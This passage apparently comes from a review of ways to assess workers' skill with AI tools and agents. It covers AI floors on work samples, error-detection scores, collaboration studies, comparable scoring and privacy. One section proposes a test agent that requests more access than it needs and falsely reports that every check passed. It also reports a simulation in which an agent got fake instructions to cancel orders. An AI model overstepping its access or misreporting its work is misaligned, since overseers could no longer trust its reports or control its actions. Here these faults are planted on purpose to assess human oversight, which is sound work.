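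In October 2026 the researchers ran about 700 such attempts with a current commercial model. Many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect. When two figures in the materials conflicted, the AI detected the conflict in all ten attempts. Simple copying failed on ten of the 16 main questions because of the work they required, but only three of those ten withstood every lazy method the researchers tried. In a later check of 155 copied answers, one reached the pass mark and 85 reached the basic level below it.

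After candidates submit their work, Peh and colleagues switch off the AI and ask them questions about what they submitted. An answer is correct if it accurately describes the candidate's own work, even if that work is wrong. A manager who sent out a wrong forecast but can explain how she reached it loses marks for the forecast but not for her understanding. These questions are a limited test of what people can do without AI, because the manager may understand a forecast she couldn't have produced herself.

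Other tasks measure whether candidates catch the AI's errors without changing things that are right. Peh and colleagues use a standard index for this,

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

where *H* is the share of errors a candidate corrects, *FA* is the share of true statements she wrongly changes, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who corrects 90% of errors but also changes 60% of true statements scores 1.0. Someone who corrects 80% and changes only 10% scores 2.1. Counting only the corrected errors would put the more suspicious candidate first.

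Peh and colleagues apply Kane's framework to their own test and find support only for the scoring and the position of the pass mark. All of that support comes from simulations, with no real candidates. They have not yet compared test results with supervisors' judgements of real work. They also work for the institute that is developing the test commercially, so independent evidence would be especially useful.

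### Evidence from real people

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others with one of two AI models. The researchers estimated each person's ability alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. These correlated at only .34, so the people who performed best alone were often not those who performed best with AI.

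That figure probably exaggerates the difference. Most people answered only three questions on their own, and among those who answered six, the correlation was .64. Even then, a good part of people's ability to work with AI seems to be separate from their ability to answer questions on their own. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three questions are too few. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are also far behind current ones.

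Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, come closer to ordinary work. They recruited 93 American freelancers and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slides, with one of five AI agents. AI models marked the results from 0 to 100. The researchers treat each mark as

$$y = s_A + s_H + \varepsilon$$

where *s<sub>A</sub>* is the agent's skill, *s<sub>H</sub>* is the worker's, and ε is chance. If one worker gets better results than another with several different agents, the model credits the worker.

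Workers' marks were unrelated to the number of messages they sent (a correlation of .05) but modestly correlated with the number of skilled behaviours in the logs (.26). This is another reason to record how people use AI as well as how much they use it. Self-reported familiarity with language models also predicted workers' estimated skill (.30), but most of their attitudes did not.

Shao and colleagues report that the top quarter of workers beat the agent working alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for the bottom quarter. This comparison is partly circular, because they ranked the workers using marks from the same sessions. Each worker also completed only about four sessions. The model may understate such uncertainty. Its estimated probability that the best agent was better than the runner-up was above 99.9%, yet that agent ranked first in only 71% of resampled datasets. Collaborative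 Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration* announced the release of the session data and rating code in August 2026, so other researchers can check the results.

### What agents change

An agent can send emails, change records or run software, so a worker can get a good result in a dangerous way. For example, she might give the agent access to the entire customer database to correct one address. The CollabSkill mark reflects only the finished work, so it would not detect this. A questionnaire about checking a chatbot's answers would not detect it either.

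Verí's list of what to test covers permissions, plans, the agent's final report and recovery from errors, such as whether the worker goes back to the last working version after a mistake or lets the agent keep patching a broken one. The list draws partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The interviews suggest what to test but don't provide a way to score it.

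An employer could build an exercise around these decisions. A worker would use an agent in a copy of the company's system. The agent would ask for more access than it needed and later report that every check had passed, even though it had skipped one. The employer would have to plant these faults because current agents may be too careful to expose a careless worker. In one simulation by Peh and colleagues, an agent received refund demands and fake instructions to cancel orders. It made no wrong refunds or cancellations, even when its own instructions were only one line.

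### Keeping scores comparable

Questions about particular tools go out of date quickly, as the list of AI tools in the Brazilian questionnaire did. An employer who repeats a survey can avoid some of this problem by keeping a fixed core of questions that don't mention a product, such as "Did you check the last AI result you passed on to a colleague?" A smaller set of replaceable questions can cover current tools and new tasks, such as approving an agent's plan.

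When the employer replaces a set of questions, it should use the old and new sets side by side once. Suppose it randomly gives half the staff the old set and half the new one, and they average 3.1 and 2.7. Because chance decided who got which, the gap of 0.4 is probably due to the questions. Later scores on the new set can then have 0.4 added:

$$Y_{\text{adjusted}} = Y_{\text{new}} + (\bar Y_{\text{old}} - \bar Y_{\text{new}})$$

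This works for group averages if the groups are large enough and both sets of questions measure the same thing. If the new questions are about supervising agents and the old ones are about chatbots, the employer should report two scores. The employer should also check the core questions, since staff may take "AI result" to mean a paragraph one year and a finished project the next.

Work samples become outdated whenever the AI model changes. Peh and colleagues recommend re-estimating every AI floor and using shared questions, called anchor items, to link the old and new versions. Even small edits to a task can matter. When they added six facts to one task's materials, the AI made a telltale mistake in 4 in 10 attempts, down from 9 in 10, although the task was no easier for people.

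### Privacy, honesty and time

Logs of AI use can contain clients' medical details, complaints about a manager or an employee's worries about her health. Video is even more intrusive. *Kolab* (2026) includes a test in which an AI model predicts how satisfied professionals were from recordings of them working with an agent. Employers often need much less detail. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used privacy-preserving methods on 249,834 real conversations and still found that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones. The insurer could keep only counts of how often assessors asked for decisions and how often they asked for rules. An outside researcher could use code numbers to link these counts to test results and give the company only group averages.

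Staff will probably answer differently if their employer can see their individual scores. Jonas might admit to a researcher that he has forgotten the rules, but not to the manager who decides his pay. Nobody can fake knowledge they don't have on a test, but assessors who fear losing the chatbot have a reason to do badly when tested without it. The company should therefore say in advance what it will do with the results and keep them out of individual appraisals. Shao and colleagues warn against using their own estimates of workers' skill to screen or evaluate individuals for employment.

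The insurer's study would take 120 working days of staff time. Using 30 randomly chosen assessors instead of all 60 would halve that, and the interval would widen only from about 3 points to 4. If the company also wants a questionnaire, assessors should complete it before the session. In Shao and colleagues' study, workers trusted agents more after using them for a few tasks, so the session itself can change the answers.

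Cook and Hatala advise collecting more and better evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm. A short questionnaire is enough when an employer wants to know how staff feel or only needs rough group averages for a decision that is easy to reverse. In *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers*, Ang, Ito and colleagues developed a 14-question survey with 425 staff of a healthcare provider in Singapore, keeping it short because the staff were busy. People with more AI training, more frequent use and higher ratings of their own literacy scored higher, but the researchers did not test anyone's skill. A hospital could reasonably use the averages to choose which department gets an introductory course first, since a wrong choice would do little harm. It would need to see what a nurse does when an AI system's advice is wrong before deciding whether she may act on that system's advice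 without a second opinion.
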